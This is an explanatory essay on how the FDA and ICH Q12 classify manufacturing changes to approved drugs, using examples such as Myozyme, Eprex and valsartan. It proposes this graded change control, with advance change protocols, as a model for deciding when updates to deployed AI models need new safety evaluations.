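# Pharmaceutical post-approval change control as a model for frequently updated AI models

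## What an approval covers, and how AI models change after release

Post-approval change control is the system by which drug regulators supervise changes to medicines that are already on sale. Companies rarely make a drug in exactly the same way for decades. They buy new equipment, find other suppliers or move to bigger factories. Any such change might alter the drug, though most do not, and the regulator cannot repeat its original review every time. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts changes by their potential to do harm. A company must wait for approval of the riskiest changes but only has to mention the mildest in a yearly report.

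Companies that build AI models also change their products after release, but most have no system like the one drug regulators use to manage such changes. A chatbot released in January may by June have had further training, new instructions and access to new tools, all under the same name and with the same published safety tests. The drug regulators' method is one possible way to decide which of those changes call for new tests.

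### What a drug approval covers

When the FDA approves a drug, the approval covers how and where the drug is made as well as the molecule itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Content and format of an NDA* lists what a company must put into a new drug application (NDA), the file on which the FDA bases its decision. For the drug substance, or active ingredient, the company must describe the method of synthesis and purification, the controls it applies during manufacture, and the name and address of the manufacturer. For the drug product, such as the finished tablet or injection, it must list every component used in the process, including those that do not end up in the product. It must also describe the production process in detail, normally in a master production record that covers the equipment.

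The same file also contains animal studies, clinical trials, and an argument that the drug's benefits exceed its risks under the conditions on the label. For any batch used to study the drug's shelf life or its bioavailability (how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream, and how fast), the company must submit the production record, the sources of the main ingredients, and the batch's test results. A reviewer can then trace a finding back to a particular lot of material and to the way the company made it.

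The trials tested material made by the old process, so if the company changes the process, someone has to show that the new material is similar enough for the trial results to apply to it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, the company must assess how a manufacturing change affects the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and potency before it distributes the altered product. It must also tell the FDA about each change to a condition established in the approved application, unless the application already allowed for the variation. In FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004), purity includes the products of the drug's own breakdown, and potency includes bioavailability.

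A change in batch size can lead a regulator to require new clinical trial data, as happened with Myozyme. The drug replaces an enzyme missing in people with Pompe disease, a rare and eventually fatal muscle disorder. The FDA approved it in April 2006 based on material from 160-litre batches. The manufacturer, Genzyme, could not meet demand at that scale and asked to make the drug in 2,000-litre batches, as Chemistry World reported in *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up*. Genzyme's data showed small differences in the carbohydrates attached to the enzyme, which play a part in its uptake into muscle. In 2008 the FDA ruled that the larger-scale material was a new drug and needed its own clinical trial data. European regulators had already approved the larger-scale material.

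Later events make the ruling harder to judge. Genzyme went on to produce the drug at 4,000 litres, and the FDA at first allowed this version only for patients aged eight and over with the late-onset form of the disease. European regulators accepted it for all patients after a physical and chemical comparison, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015). Genzyme planned a trial in 24 infants to compare the two scales and had enrolled four of them when, in August 2014, the FDA concluded that the versions were biochemically and clinically comparable. BioCentury noted that both came from the same cell line. The 2014 finding concerned the 4,000-litre product, so it does not prove that the FDA misjudged the 2,000-litre one, but it suggests that a change of process can keep a product restricted for years even when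 the product is, for practical purposes, the same.

By contrast, a change to the anaemia drug Eprex appears to have caused harm even though the active ingredient stayed the same. In 1998 its makers switched to a new stabiliser, polysorbate 80, which keeps the protein intact. Around that time doctors began to report pure red cell aplasia, in which the bone marrow almost stops producing red blood cells, mainly in kidney patients who received the drug by injection under the skin. Aapro, Gascón and colleagues (2019) describe two suspected causes in *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease*. The new formula may have interacted with substances leaching from the existing rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, or it may have made the protein more likely to clump when the syringes got warm. The rate of the condition fell by 83% worldwide after the makers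 switched to Teflon-coated stoppers and handling and storage became stricter. Because both measures were introduced, the fall does not show which explanation is right.

### Why batch tests are not enough

The company cannot rely only on testing the new batches and selling them if they pass. Manufacturers test a drug against a specification, which lists the tests, the procedure for each, and the limits that the drug must meet. But FDA's *Q6A Specifications* (2000), a guidance that American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on, says that these tests confirm quality and do not characterise the drug completely. The list is short, and the company draws it up from what it learned while developing this product by this process.

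Most tests use up the tablets, so a manufacturer can test only a sample of each batch. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of testing 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in a thousand is defective, the batch contains 2,000 bad tablets, but a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of containing none of them.

A bigger sample would help with that, but not with a defect that the test cannot detect. In 2018 manufacturers found a probable carcinogen in valsartan, a common blood pressure drug. In *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation*, the FDA's commissioner, Gottlieb, and its head of drug evaluation, Woodcock, explained that nobody had caught it earlier because someone has to recognise that an impurity could form before anyone knows to test for it. The manufacturer must assess each change to its process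 and choose tests that can detect the impurities it expects, according to FDA's *Q&A on angiotensin II receptor blocker (ARB) medication class investigation*, but those tests may miss impurities that nobody expects.

So regulators watch the process as well as the product. The *Guideline on General Principles*, an older FDA text on checking manufacturing processes, gives as a basic principle that inspection and testing cannot put quality into a finished product. Readings from the process can also be better evidence than product tests. For a drug sterilised in its final container, the temperature, pressure and duration of the treatment predict sterility more reliably than a test of the end product, and regulators may let the company release batches based on those readings. Similarly, a drug from a factory that breaks the manufacturing rules is legally "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong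 with the drug itself.

### What can change in a released AI model

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training sets these weights. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described how it trains its models in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It starts with a base model that has already been through the first and largest round of training, and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes its own responses, OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT at the time, received five major updates through this later training in its first year.

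Users never interact with a model's weights alone. The system also includes instructions, filters, outside programs and a good deal of ordinary software, and a company can change any of these separately.

| What changes | What it is | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The numbers that the first, largest round of training produces | The developer puts a newly trained model behind an old product name |
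| Later training | Further rounds that shape how the model answers | The developer adds a reward for answers that users mark with a thumbs-up |
| Fine-tune | Further training on a smaller set of data, by the developer or a customer | A law firm trains the model on its own contracts |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | A shop adds a line telling its assistant to keep answers short |
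| Tools and permissions | Outside programs that the model can operate, and what it may do with them | An assistant that could only read a user's e-mail can now send it |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that screen requests and answers | The developer loosens a filter that kept blocking chemistry homework |
| Computing effort per answer | How much working-out the model does before it replies | The developer raises the limit from one minute to an hour |
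| Serving software and hardware | The programs and chips that run the model | The developer moves the model to chips that round numbers slightly differently |

A new base model, later training and a fine-tune all alter the weights. The other changes can leave the weights exactly as they were and still matter as much. An assistant that misreads a message and drafts a foolish reply does little damage while a person still has to press "send". If the assistant has permission to send, the same error reaches the recipient. Computing effort matters too, because testing whether a model can do a dangerous task in a minute shows little about what it can do in an hour. A change may also matter only in combination with a part that stayed the same, as perhaps happened with the Eprex stoppers. A longer time limit could be harmless in a chatbot that only talks but less so in one that can run programs.

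Responsibility is also more divided for AI models than for drugs. One company holds a drug's approval and is responsible for changes to the drug. With AI, the developer may train the model, a customer may fine-tune it and write the system prompt, and a cloud company may own the chips. Each can change its part without the others knowing.

### The evaluation record

An AI model's closest equivalent to the drug application is its evaluation record, which documents the tests, results and judgements behind a claim that a particular version is safe enough to release. A useful record would identify the version and its settings, list the tests with their scores and pass marks, and show who made the decision and why.

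OpenAI described its checks on new model versions in 2025. The company ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff talked to the model to see whether anything felt wrong. Safety tests covered malicious requests and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small number of users then tried the new version. For models that might be among the most capable in the world, the company also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it did red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI reported its safety testing for big launches in documents called system cards. For a smaller update, outsiders might have had only the card from the original launch.

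Each result in such a record describes one version of the model in one configuration. If the testers kept the safety filter on and gave the model no access to e-mail, their results support releasing it in that configuration. Applying the results to a different configuration or version requires a further argument. Sometimes that argument is easy, as when the developer corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt. It may be hard when the developer fine-tunes the model on new data, and the developer may not know how hard until it reruns the tests.

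AI developers have some advantages over drug makers in testing. Copies of a model's weights are identical, while tablets vary slightly, and testing does not use the model up, so a developer can ask it a million questions where a drug maker might test 100 tablets. But the tablets in a batch are meant to be alike, so a chemist can learn a good deal about the rest from a sample. Conversations with a model vary more. Users make requests that no tester thought of, and a million questions about other subjects do not test how the model handles those requests. The limit that Gottlieb and Woodcock described for impurities probably applies more strongly to AI models.

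### When does the old record stop counting?

A drug company that changes its manufacturing process has to ask whether the old trials still support the new product. An AI developer that changes a model has to ask the same about its old evaluations. If every edit invalidated them, a developer that adjusts its system prompt twice a week would be testing constantly, or more likely would stop taking the evaluations seriously. But if they stayed valid regardless of edits, after some months they would describe a product that nobody uses any more. Drug regulators use a graded system that falls between these extremes, and two differences between drugs and AI models affect whether AI developers could adopt it.

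Most AI models need no approval before release. The FDA can grade changes to a drug because the company holds an approval, which the FDA can refuse to extend to the altered product. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot usually holds no such approval. AI in medical devices is an important exception, and some laws now put duties on developers of the most capable models. Elsewhere, developers classify their own changes, and it is not obvious who would receive reports of them.

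The other difference is how quickly a mistake can be reversed. A company can recall a faulty drug that is still on the shelves, but not pills that patients have already swallowed. The FDA says it cannot force a drug recall, though it can warn the public and seize the drug. Software updates are easier to reverse. When OpenAI decided to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took around 24 hours. A change that a company can reverse in a day may well deserve a lighter review beforehand than one it cannot. This holds only if somebody notices the fault, and a rollback does not undo advice that a user has already followed or an email that an assistant has already sent. It also does not reach models whose weights the developer has published for download, because the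 copies are on other people's machines.

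## The FDA's rule for changes to an approved drug

The FDA's graded system is set out in 21 CFR 314.70, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. Before a company changes how it makes an approved drug, it must judge whether the change has a substantial, moderate or minimal potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as these may affect safety or effectiveness. That level determines the reporting category, and so whether the company must get approval, give notice or only record the change. The moderate level has two versions, which makes four categories in all.

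| Reporting category | Potential for harm | When the company may sell the changed drug | Some of the rule's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-approval supplement | Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | A new formulation; a new sterilisation method; a change in synthesis that may alter the impurities |
| Changes-being-effected supplement, 30 days (CBE-30) | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the filing, unless it objects | For a protein drug, equipment of a different design that leaves the process unchanged; dropping a test because an official book of drug standards has dropped it |
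| Changes-being-effected supplement, immediate (CBE-0) | Moderate, in a class the FDA has designated | When the FDA receives the filing | An extra test in the specification; a stronger warning on the label |
| Annual report | Minimal | Once the company has assessed the change | A replacement machine of the same design and operating principle; less of an ingredient that only adds colour |

Several commenters asked the FDA to define "substantial", "moderate" and "minimal", but it declined. When it published the final rule in 2004 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, it explained that the rule covers many kinds of change to many kinds of product, and that examples would best convey what the terms mean. The regulation therefore sets broad categories, and the FDA supplies the detail in guidance documents, which it can revise more quickly. If a guidance document provides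 a less burdensome procedure for a particular change, the company must use it.

Some edits, such as correcting spelling mistakes or reformatting a batch record, are so minor that the FDA does not expect companies to report them even in the lowest category. Other changes are too big for a supplement. A 505(b)(2) application lets a company rely partly on studies it did not run itself. The company cannot use a supplement to that application to switch to a different active ingredient, because that makes the product a different drug.

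### One syrup, four changes

If the manufacturer of a prescription cough syrup decides to use less red colouring, the change is minor, so the company assesses the effect, starts selling the paler syrup and describes the change in its next annual report.

Next it moves to a taller, narrower bottle, made of the same glass and holding the same amount. For a non-sterile liquid this is a CBE-0 change. The company sends the FDA a supplement and may ship the new bottles as soon as the FDA receives it.

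Then the marketing department wants a larger bottle with more syrup in it. This change is normally a CBE-30, even though the glass and the syrup stay the same, because the FDA is concerned about how patients will use the bottle. A few drugs can cause permanent liver damage if people take them for too long, and others, such as antibiotics, may not work if people stop too early, so a bottle that holds the wrong amount can lead patients to misuse the drug. If the bottle went only to pharmacists, who measured out each patient's amount, the FDA would treat the larger size like a change of shape.

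Finally, the company wants to replace the glass with plastic. Unless a guidance makes an exception for that plastic, this change needs a prior-approval supplement, because substances from the packaging might get into the syrup. A further reason, which the FDA gave in the Federal Register, is that packaging makers usually disclose their recipes only to the FDA, so the drug company may not know what to test for.

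If the company filed for the larger bottle and the plastic bottle on 1 March, it could start selling the larger one on 31 March unless the FDA objected. Under its current targets, the FDA would aim to decide on the plastic one by 1 July. It would hear about the paler colour after the other two changes, even though patients would probably notice the colour first.

How a change is classified depends on the product and how people take it. If the syrup were a sterile injection, the taller bottle would generally be a major change, since even a small alteration to the container can let microbes in. Packaging is also more likely to leach into an injected drug than into a tablet, and anything that leaches into an injection goes straight into the body.

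### The evidence is the same on every route

A company must assess a change before selling the altered drug, even if it will mention the change only in an annual report. In a prior-approval supplement, the company describes the change in detail, identifies the products and sites involved, and sets out its studies and the resulting data. For biological products and for sterilisation, it adds its plans for validating the process and a list of its relevant operating procedures. A CBE-30 supplement contains all of this, plus the reason for the change and the date the company will make it.

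An annual report requires nearly as much information about a change as a supplement does. It must include a statement that the company has assessed the change, a full description, the date the change took effect and the test data. The FDA told commenters that the information a company submits in support of a change does not depend on the reporting category, so a less strict category reduces the company's waiting time but not the testing it must do.

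The FDA also wants companies to describe changes specifically. "A change in the drug product specification" is too vague for a reviewer to tell whether the company chose the right category. A reviewer can tell if the company writes that it has deleted the friability test, which measures how easily tablets crumble. The dates also matter because they show which batches a change may have affected and let reviewers compare batches made before and after it.

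### Why good test results do not earn a lighter category

The sharpest dispute over the rule was about what should count as evidence of risk. Some commenters argued that a change may look dangerous at first because nobody knows what it will do, but that most of that danger is gone once the company has made the new material, tested it and found no harm. They said good results should move the change to a lighter category.

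The FDA rejected this because the law ties the category to the potential for harm, not to what the company's studies find. The FDA also wanted to check whether those studies could have detected the harm. Its example in the Federal Register was a slow-release drug whose maker believes that a laboratory test of how fast the drug dissolves can replace measurements in people. If the company is wrong and acts without waiting for the FDA, patients may receive a drug that their bodies absorb differently.

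A company's own assessment results can move a change to a stricter category but not a looser one. For example, if a company assesses a CBE-30 change and finds a new breakdown product in the drug, it must file a prior-approval supplement, even if it considers the new substance harmless.

Sterility testing shows why the FDA puts so little weight on passing a test. A batch reliably fails the standard sterility test only if at least 14% of it is contaminated. This roughly matches a sample of 20 containers, with which a batch at that level would pass about 5% of the time (0.86^20). But the FDA normally expects fewer than one contaminated unit in a million for drugs sterilised in their final containers, and fewer than one in a thousand for drugs sterilised first and then filled into containers under sterile conditions. A batch with 1% of its containers contaminated, ten times the looser limit,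 would still pass a 20-container test about four times in five. The FDA therefore reviews the evidence that the sterilisation process works, and it treats any change that "may affect" sterility as major unless a guidance makes an exception.

The method assumes that somebody can judge a change's potential for harm before making it. Several commenters thought this usually worked for finished products but was less suitable for active ingredients, where a company may learn what a change has done only from the data it collects afterwards. The FDA replied that it had issued separate guidance on active ingredients, but that does not really settle the objection. In practice, the FDA errs on the side of caution when the effect is uncertain. Commenters asked it to require prior approval only for changes "likely to affect" the impurities, and it kept "may affect". The objection probably applies more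 strongly to AI models, because a developer often cannot predict what a fine-tune will do beyond its intended purpose.

### Adding a test and dropping one

A company may start using an extra test or a stricter manufacturing control as soon as the FDA receives the supplement. Commenters asked why they had to file a supplement for an improvement. The FDA answered that whether a change adds assurance of quality is a matter of judgement. Harsher sterilisation, for instance, should in theory kill more microbes, but it may also damage the container and let new ones in. The FDA added that if companies reported these changes only in an annual report, a bad change could be in effect for a year before anyone at the agency saw it.

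Dropping a test or loosening a limit is a major change if the company does it on its own initiative. It is a CBE-30 change if the company does it to follow the United States Pharmacopeia, a book of drug standards published by an independent body, because that body has already reviewed the change and the FDA has had a chance to comment. A company that replaces a method that can measure impurities with one that cannot must report the change as deleting the impurities test. AI developers often revise their safety tests, and the same reasoning would apply to a new test that misses faults the old one caught.

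### What happens in the 30 days

The FDA uses the waiting period for a CBE-30 change to check that the company has chosen the right category and included all the required information. The period is too short for a proper review, and the FDA does not attempt one. If the change is in fact a major one, the FDA tells the company, which must then wait for approval. If information is missing, the company must supply it before selling the changed drug.

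One commenter complained that this delayed the industry without any added assurance of approval, and made reviewers look at the same filing twice. The FDA replied that many of these changes had previously needed full approval, and that the 30 days let it catch the ones that companies had misclassified. That seems reasonable, but the FDA aims to finish reviewing these supplements within six months, so patients may take the changed drug for about five months before the agency reaches a decision. If it then refuses approval, it can order the company to stop distribution, though it said it would first try to resolve the problem without taking the drug off the market.

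### Agreeing on the tests in advance

A company that expects to make the same kind of change repeatedly can ask the FDA to approve a change protocol, which sets out the type of change, the tests the company will run and the results needed to show that the change has not harmed the drug. The protocol needs a prior-approval supplement unless it was part of the original application, and any later amendment to it also needs one. After approving the protocol, the FDA may let the company report the changes in a lighter category. The international guideline ICH Q12 and the FDA's rules for medical devices allow similar protocols.

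A protocol is the main way a company can use test results to get a lighter category for a change, because the FDA examines the tests and pass marks before anyone has results. A company that picks its tests after making the change may, even in good faith, pick ones that the new product will pass. Commenters had also asked for decision trees, which would assign a category based on the answers to a series of questions, and the FDA suggested that companies submit them as part of a protocol.

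### When the original data are in doubt

One item in the list of major changes, paragraph (b)(2)(viii), depends on the integrity of the data behind a drug's application, not on the size of the change. If the FDA has significant questions about that data, it may carry out a validity assessment. While the application is subject to one, changes to the drug require prior approval. Some other items in the list make exceptions for moderate and minor changes, but this one makes none, so read literally, it would require the syrup company to get approval before reducing the red colouring in its syrup.

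Validity assessments came out of a scandal over generic drugs. A House subcommittee began investigating in July 1988. According to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), four agency employees had accepted illegal gratuities from generic drug companies, and eleven companies had falsified data in their applications.

Under the policy that followed, the FDA generally postpones its scientific review of a pending application until it knows whether the data are reliable. The policy counts supplements as applications, so a company under suspicion may wait much longer than usual for approval of a change. If the FDA finds that fraud has made the data unreliable, it ordinarily moves to withdraw approval, even if the company offers new data. The company must then file a new application, and its chief executive or another senior official must certify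 that the contents are true. The company must also bring in outside consultants to look for further wrongdoing, and give the FDA their reports as soon as it receives them itself. The FDA names the companies concerned on its public *Application Integrity Policy List*.

This severity is reasonable because a company usually defends a change by showing that the new product is as good as the old one, and that comparison is of little use if nobody knows how good the old one was. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it learned that its test questions had leaked into the model's training data, since the old scores would no longer be a sound basis for comparison. However, the FDA's policy deals with fraud, bribery and false statements, while a leak could easily be an accident.

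### How the categories became lighter

The earlier version of the rule was stricter. For example, a company needed prior approval for any change in the site where it made a finished drug. In the 1990s the FDA funded experimental research at the University of Maryland and other universities into which manufacturing changes affect the performance of ordinary tablets and capsules. It used the results to write the Scale-up and Postapproval Changes (SUPAC) guidances, which reduced scrutiny of changes that were unlikely to matter.

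Congress adopted the approach in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. The FDA proposed a rule in June 1999, received comments from more than 30 companies, trade associations and others, and published the final version in April 2004. It estimated that companies would move about 1,283 changes from supplements to annual reports. Companies could now report most site changes for finished drugs in a CBE-30 supplement or an annual report. For the common kinds of product that SUPAC covered, they generally no longer had to report moving production to another building at the same site.

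The law also allows the FDA to move a type of change up a category if new evidence shows it is riskier than people thought, but the best-documented moves have been downwards. The number of supplements kept increasing after 2004, and the FDA looked at what companies were sending. In 2014 it issued a guidance listing more low-risk changes that belonged in annual reports, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *US FDA calls for annual reports of postapproval manufacturing changes* described. Companies still had to consider whether each change was really minor in their own circumstances, and to keep the supporting records in case the FDA asked for them.

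### Review times and the number of filings

The FDA's review targets come from agreements with the industry, whose fees help pay for the reviews. For brand-name and biological drugs, the agency aims to act on 90% of prior-approval manufacturing supplements within four months and 90% of other manufacturing supplements within six. Acting on a supplement can mean turning it down. For filings from fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024, the agency acted on time in 97% and 98% of cases, respectively, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act* report for 2025.

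Companies submitted 1,411 prior-approval supplements and 1,796 lighter ones in fiscal 2024. The preliminary figures for fiscal 2025 are 1,667 and 1,787. The previous year's FDA *Performance Report to Congress* on the same programme gives 973 and 1,450 for fiscal 2019. Prior-approval filings therefore rose by 71% in six years and lighter ones by 23%, which is surprising after so much effort to move changes into the lighter categories. The 2025 figures may change. The FDA first counted 1,506 prior-approval supplements for 2024 and later cut the number by 95, while the count of lighter supplements rose by 105, probably because some filings had changed category.

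Generic drugs add roughly the same number. The FDA acted on 1,730 prior-approval supplements for generics from fiscal 2024, 98% of them on time, according to its *Performance Report to Congress* on the generic drug programme. The FDA aims to act on a standard supplement within six months, or ten if it has to inspect a factory first. These totals exclude annual reports, so they don't show how many minor changes companies make.

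The present targets run until September 2027. The government must send Congress the next set of agreements by 15 January 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. A company may ask for a faster review if public health requires it or if delay would cause extraordinary hardship, such as when a supplier suddenly stops deliveries. Poor planning does not qualify. A four-month wait is tolerable for most drugs because companies do not often make major changes to the same product. A company that made a major change every month would have four supplements pending by the time it received its first answer.

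## ICH Q12: agreeing in advance which changes matter

The FDA's categories apply only in the United States. A company that sells a drug in a hundred countries may have to clear one manufacturing change with a hundred regulators, each with its own categories, paperwork and waiting times. Until all of them approve it, the company has to make the old version for some markets and the new version for others, or delay the change everywhere.

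Zavialov, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *ICH Q12*, reported that even a simple change could take more than five years to get regulatory approval worldwide. They gave the example of a central laboratory that wanted to use a single efficient method to test products containing 20 different active ingredients. The products were sold in 176 countries, so the switch involved 6,364 licences and would take ten years or more.

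*A Global Industry Survey on Post-Approval Change Management and Use of Reliance* (Deavin, Hossain et al., 2024) cites two larger sets of company records. Pfizer tracked more than 790 changes in 97 countries between 2016 and 2020. Changes took at least two years to reach a 90% chance of approval in 63% of the countries, and at least three years in 15%. A study of over 145,000 changes from 18 companies found that only one national regulator had approved every change within six months. All these figures come from drug companies, which would like faster approvals, and Pfizer's measure describes the slower cases, not the typical wait. Even so, the delays are long compared with the FDA's four-month target.

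Regulators also disagree about which changes are risky. If a company tightens a drug's specification, European rules let it make the change and tell the regulator afterwards. Deavin and colleagues surveyed company experts in 2023 about 28 countries outside Europe and North America, and found that only three matched the European category and timing for ordinary small-molecule drugs.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies write common technical guidelines, adopted Q12 in November 2019 to make post-approval changes faster and more predictable. The guideline took more than five years to write. An early draft would have let regulators opt out of the parts that conflicted with their national laws. According to Zavialov and colleagues, a prominent motive in some regions was to protect income from fees, which would fall if companies submitted fewer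 filings. ICH eventually replaced the opt-out with a recommendation that regulators publish their plans for applying the guideline.

### Established conditions and supportive information

A company cannot always tell which manufacturing details in its drug application it may change without notifying the regulator. Under ICH Q12, *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), the company divides these details into two kinds. Established conditions are the legally binding elements necessary to assure quality, and the company must notify the regulator if it changes one. Everything else is supportive information, which the company can change under its own quality system, though inspectors may later check the changes.

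Established conditions generally include the drug's composition, the factories, the order of the manufacturing steps, the tests and limits in the specification, and the shelf life. Supportive information generally includes reports on how the company developed and validated the process, and results from individual batches. The company still has to submit the supportive information in as much detail as before, because the regulator uses it to judge whether the list of established conditions is right.

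To draw up the list, the company first assesses the risk of each process setting, such as reaction temperature. It uses experiments and past experience to judge how much the setting could affect quality and how severe the harm would be. It also checks whether the range it has studied covers the variation it expects in practice. A setting becomes an established condition if it is critical to quality, or if the company cannot reasonably rule out an effect on quality. A company will therefore usually have to list any setting it has not studied.

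The company then assesses the risk of changing each condition, given the other controls in the process, and uses that assessment to propose a reporting category. A critical setting can still get a fairly light category if a later test would catch a mistake. The regulator decides whether to accept the list and the categories. Under *ICH Q12* (2021), FDA's draft guidance on applying the guideline in the United States, a company that lists three of a step's five settings must explain why it left out the other two.

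Q12's categories are close to the FDA's. Prior approval corresponds to a prior-approval supplement, a moderate notification to a CBE-30, and a low notification to a CBE-0 or an annual report. A fourth level, below these, requires only that the company keep its own record.

### Mixing a powder three ways

FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021) includes the worked examples from the Q12 annexes. One covers a tablet-making step in which a machine blends the powdered active ingredient with three inactive ones. If the blend is uneven, some tablets will contain too much of the drug and others too little. The example compares a company that has studied the step very little, one that has studied it thoroughly, and one that has also installed an instrument to monitor the powder as it mixes.

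| Element | Little study | More study | More study and an online analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle size of the active ingredient | 20–50 µm; prior approval to widen | 5–200 µm; moderate notification to widen | 5–200 µm; moderate notification to widen |
| Moisture in the active ingredient | Below 1.0%; moderate notification | No report | No report |
| Mixing principle | Diffusion; prior approval | Diffusion; prior approval | Diffusion; prior approval |
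| Type of mixer | V-shaped drum; moderate notification | V-shaped drum; low notification | No report |
| Increasing the batch size more than tenfold | From 200 kg; moderate notification | From 200 kg; low notification | From 200–600 kg; low notification |
| Mixing speed and time | 20 turns a minute for 20 minutes; moderate notification | 10–20 turns a minute for 15–25 minutes; moderate notification to go outside | Usually 15 turns a minute for 20 minutes; no report |
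| Method of measuring evenness | Laboratory test; moderate notification | Not tested | Online analyser; prior approval |
| Limit on unevenness | 5%; moderate notification | Not tested | 5%; moderate notification |

The company that has done little study has tested only particles between 20 and 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Widening that range needs prior approval, because larger or smaller particles might mix unevenly or dissolve at a different rate. Narrowing it is low-risk and needs only a low notification.

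The second company ran designed experiments, which vary several factors in a planned way, on particles from 5 to 200 micrometres. It found that particle size had no effect on how the drug dissolved and that the blend stayed even across that range. Its permitted range is six and a half times as wide, and going beyond it requires a moderate notification instead of prior approval. The experiments also showed that moisture did not matter within the range it tested, so moisture is no longer an established condition.

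The second company can also vary the mixing speed and time within set ranges without telling anyone, while the first must file a notification to slow mixing from 20 turns a minute to 18. The second company can even stop testing each blend for evenness, because it studied how the powders separate and found the risk low enough.

Under Q12, a company can earn flexibility by learning more about its process. The FDA does not let good test results move a change into a less strict reporting category afterwards. Q12 is compatible with that rule because the regulator agrees to the category before the company makes the change.

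More study does not always lead to a lighter category. In another example from the annexes, a company grows cells that produce an antibody. With little study, it has to keep the temperature between 37 and 38°C and get prior approval to change that range. With more study, the range widens to 36–39°C and changing it needs only a moderate notification. But changes to "input Y", the annex's name for an ingredient or setting, need prior approval in both cases, because the experiments confirmed that it strongly affects one of the sugars attached to the antibody. The test for microbes also stays in the strictest category however much the company knows, because contamination at that stage would be so serious.

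### When the company controls the result

The third company in the blending example measures evenness with a near-infrared analyser, which shines light on the powder and estimates its composition from the reflected light. The system uses the readings to adjust the mixer. Mixing speed and time are still critical to the blend, but the company may change them without reporting it because the analyser confirms the result on every batch.

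In exchange, the analyser becomes much harder to change. The first company needs only a moderate notification to replace its laboratory test, while the third needs prior approval to change the principle on which its analyser works. The annex does not explain this difference, but the likely reason is that the first company also has a fixed mixing speed and time to fall back on. If the third company's analyser gives false readings, the mixer may follow them and produce a bad blend that appears good.

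The antibody example supports this explanation. When a company measures the sugar during production, it can drop the sugar from the final tests on the drug. According to the annex, changing the production test then needs prior approval because no final test covers the sugar.

A company that controls the result rather than the settings relies on its instruments to show that quality is maintained. This works only if the company measures everything that matters, and an analyser set up to check evenness may miss other faults. ICH therefore expects companies using this approach to monitor every material property and setting that could affect quality, and to keep their equipment qualified. An AI developer allowed to change a model freely as long as it passed a fixed set of tests would face the same issue, because the tests would then need at least as much protection as the model.

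The examples are invented, and the FDA warns companies not to use them as templates. In the FDA's own sample document for the same blending step, a company that replaces the mixer with another that works on the same principle reports the change in its annual report.

### The two steps of a change protocol

An established condition and its category determine whom a company should inform about a change. Unlike a change protocol, they do not specify the tests the company must run to show that the change is safe. The FDA describes this as the main difference between the two.

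Suppose a company plans to start making its tablets at a second factory next year. In the first step, it submits a protocol that sets out the tests it will run, the results needed to pass, a risk assessment and a proposed reporting category. The regulator may approve the protocol before the new factory has made any tablets.

In the second step the company makes the tablets and runs the tests. If every result meets the agreed limits, it reports the change in the lighter category. If any result fails, the company can no longer use the protocol and must use the ordinary procedure, and it cannot argue afterwards that the failed test was unimportant.

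Before using the protocol, the company must also check that its original risk assessment still holds. If it has since learned that the move is riskier than it thought, the lighter category no longer applies. Small unplanned adjustments are usually acceptable if the company can justify them, but a significant one, such as reordering the manufacturing steps, needs a separate filing.

A protocol can cover several products, for example if a company wants to fit the same new stopper to all of them. It can also be reusable. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts reusable protocols if the conditions and pass marks are specific enough and will stay relevant for as long as the company plans to use them, according to its *Questions and answers on post approval change management protocols (PACMP)* (2025). If each use would need its own adaptations, the agency may reject the protocol or let the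 company keep it without the lighter category, in which case the company would still know in advance what evidence it needed.

The EU has had change protocols since 2010, well before Q12. It calls changes "variations". A company needs approval for a Type II variation, gives notice before making a Type IB, and can make a Type IA before reporting it. A protocol typically lowers a change's category by one level. If the company departs from the protocol even slightly, for instance by making a smaller batch than planned, it has to file a Type IB instead of a Type IA and justify the difference.

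The tests themselves may need updating. Under Q12, replacing a test with one that is at least as good at detecting harm normally requires only a notification, while a more significant change may need prior approval. The EMA is stricter about pass marks. It treats any change to them, or the addition or removal of a test, as a Type II variation.

### The lifecycle document and frequent changes

Q12 also introduces a lifecycle document, which lists a product's established conditions, their reporting categories, any change protocols and the company's promises of further work. It is usually a table with references to the scientific arguments elsewhere in the application. The company updates it when it files a change, so a reviewer or factory inspector can see what the regulator has agreed to without searching through years of correspondence.

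Many older drugs have no agreed list of established conditions. For these, chapter 8 of Q12 offers a structured approach to common kinds of change. ICH has written out the steps for one kind, changes to the laboratory methods used to test drugs, and suggests that similar approaches could cover batch size and packaging. A company that follows these steps and meets all the criteria can make the change and notify the regulator immediately or later, without negotiating a protocol for each product. Some regions may still require prior approval.

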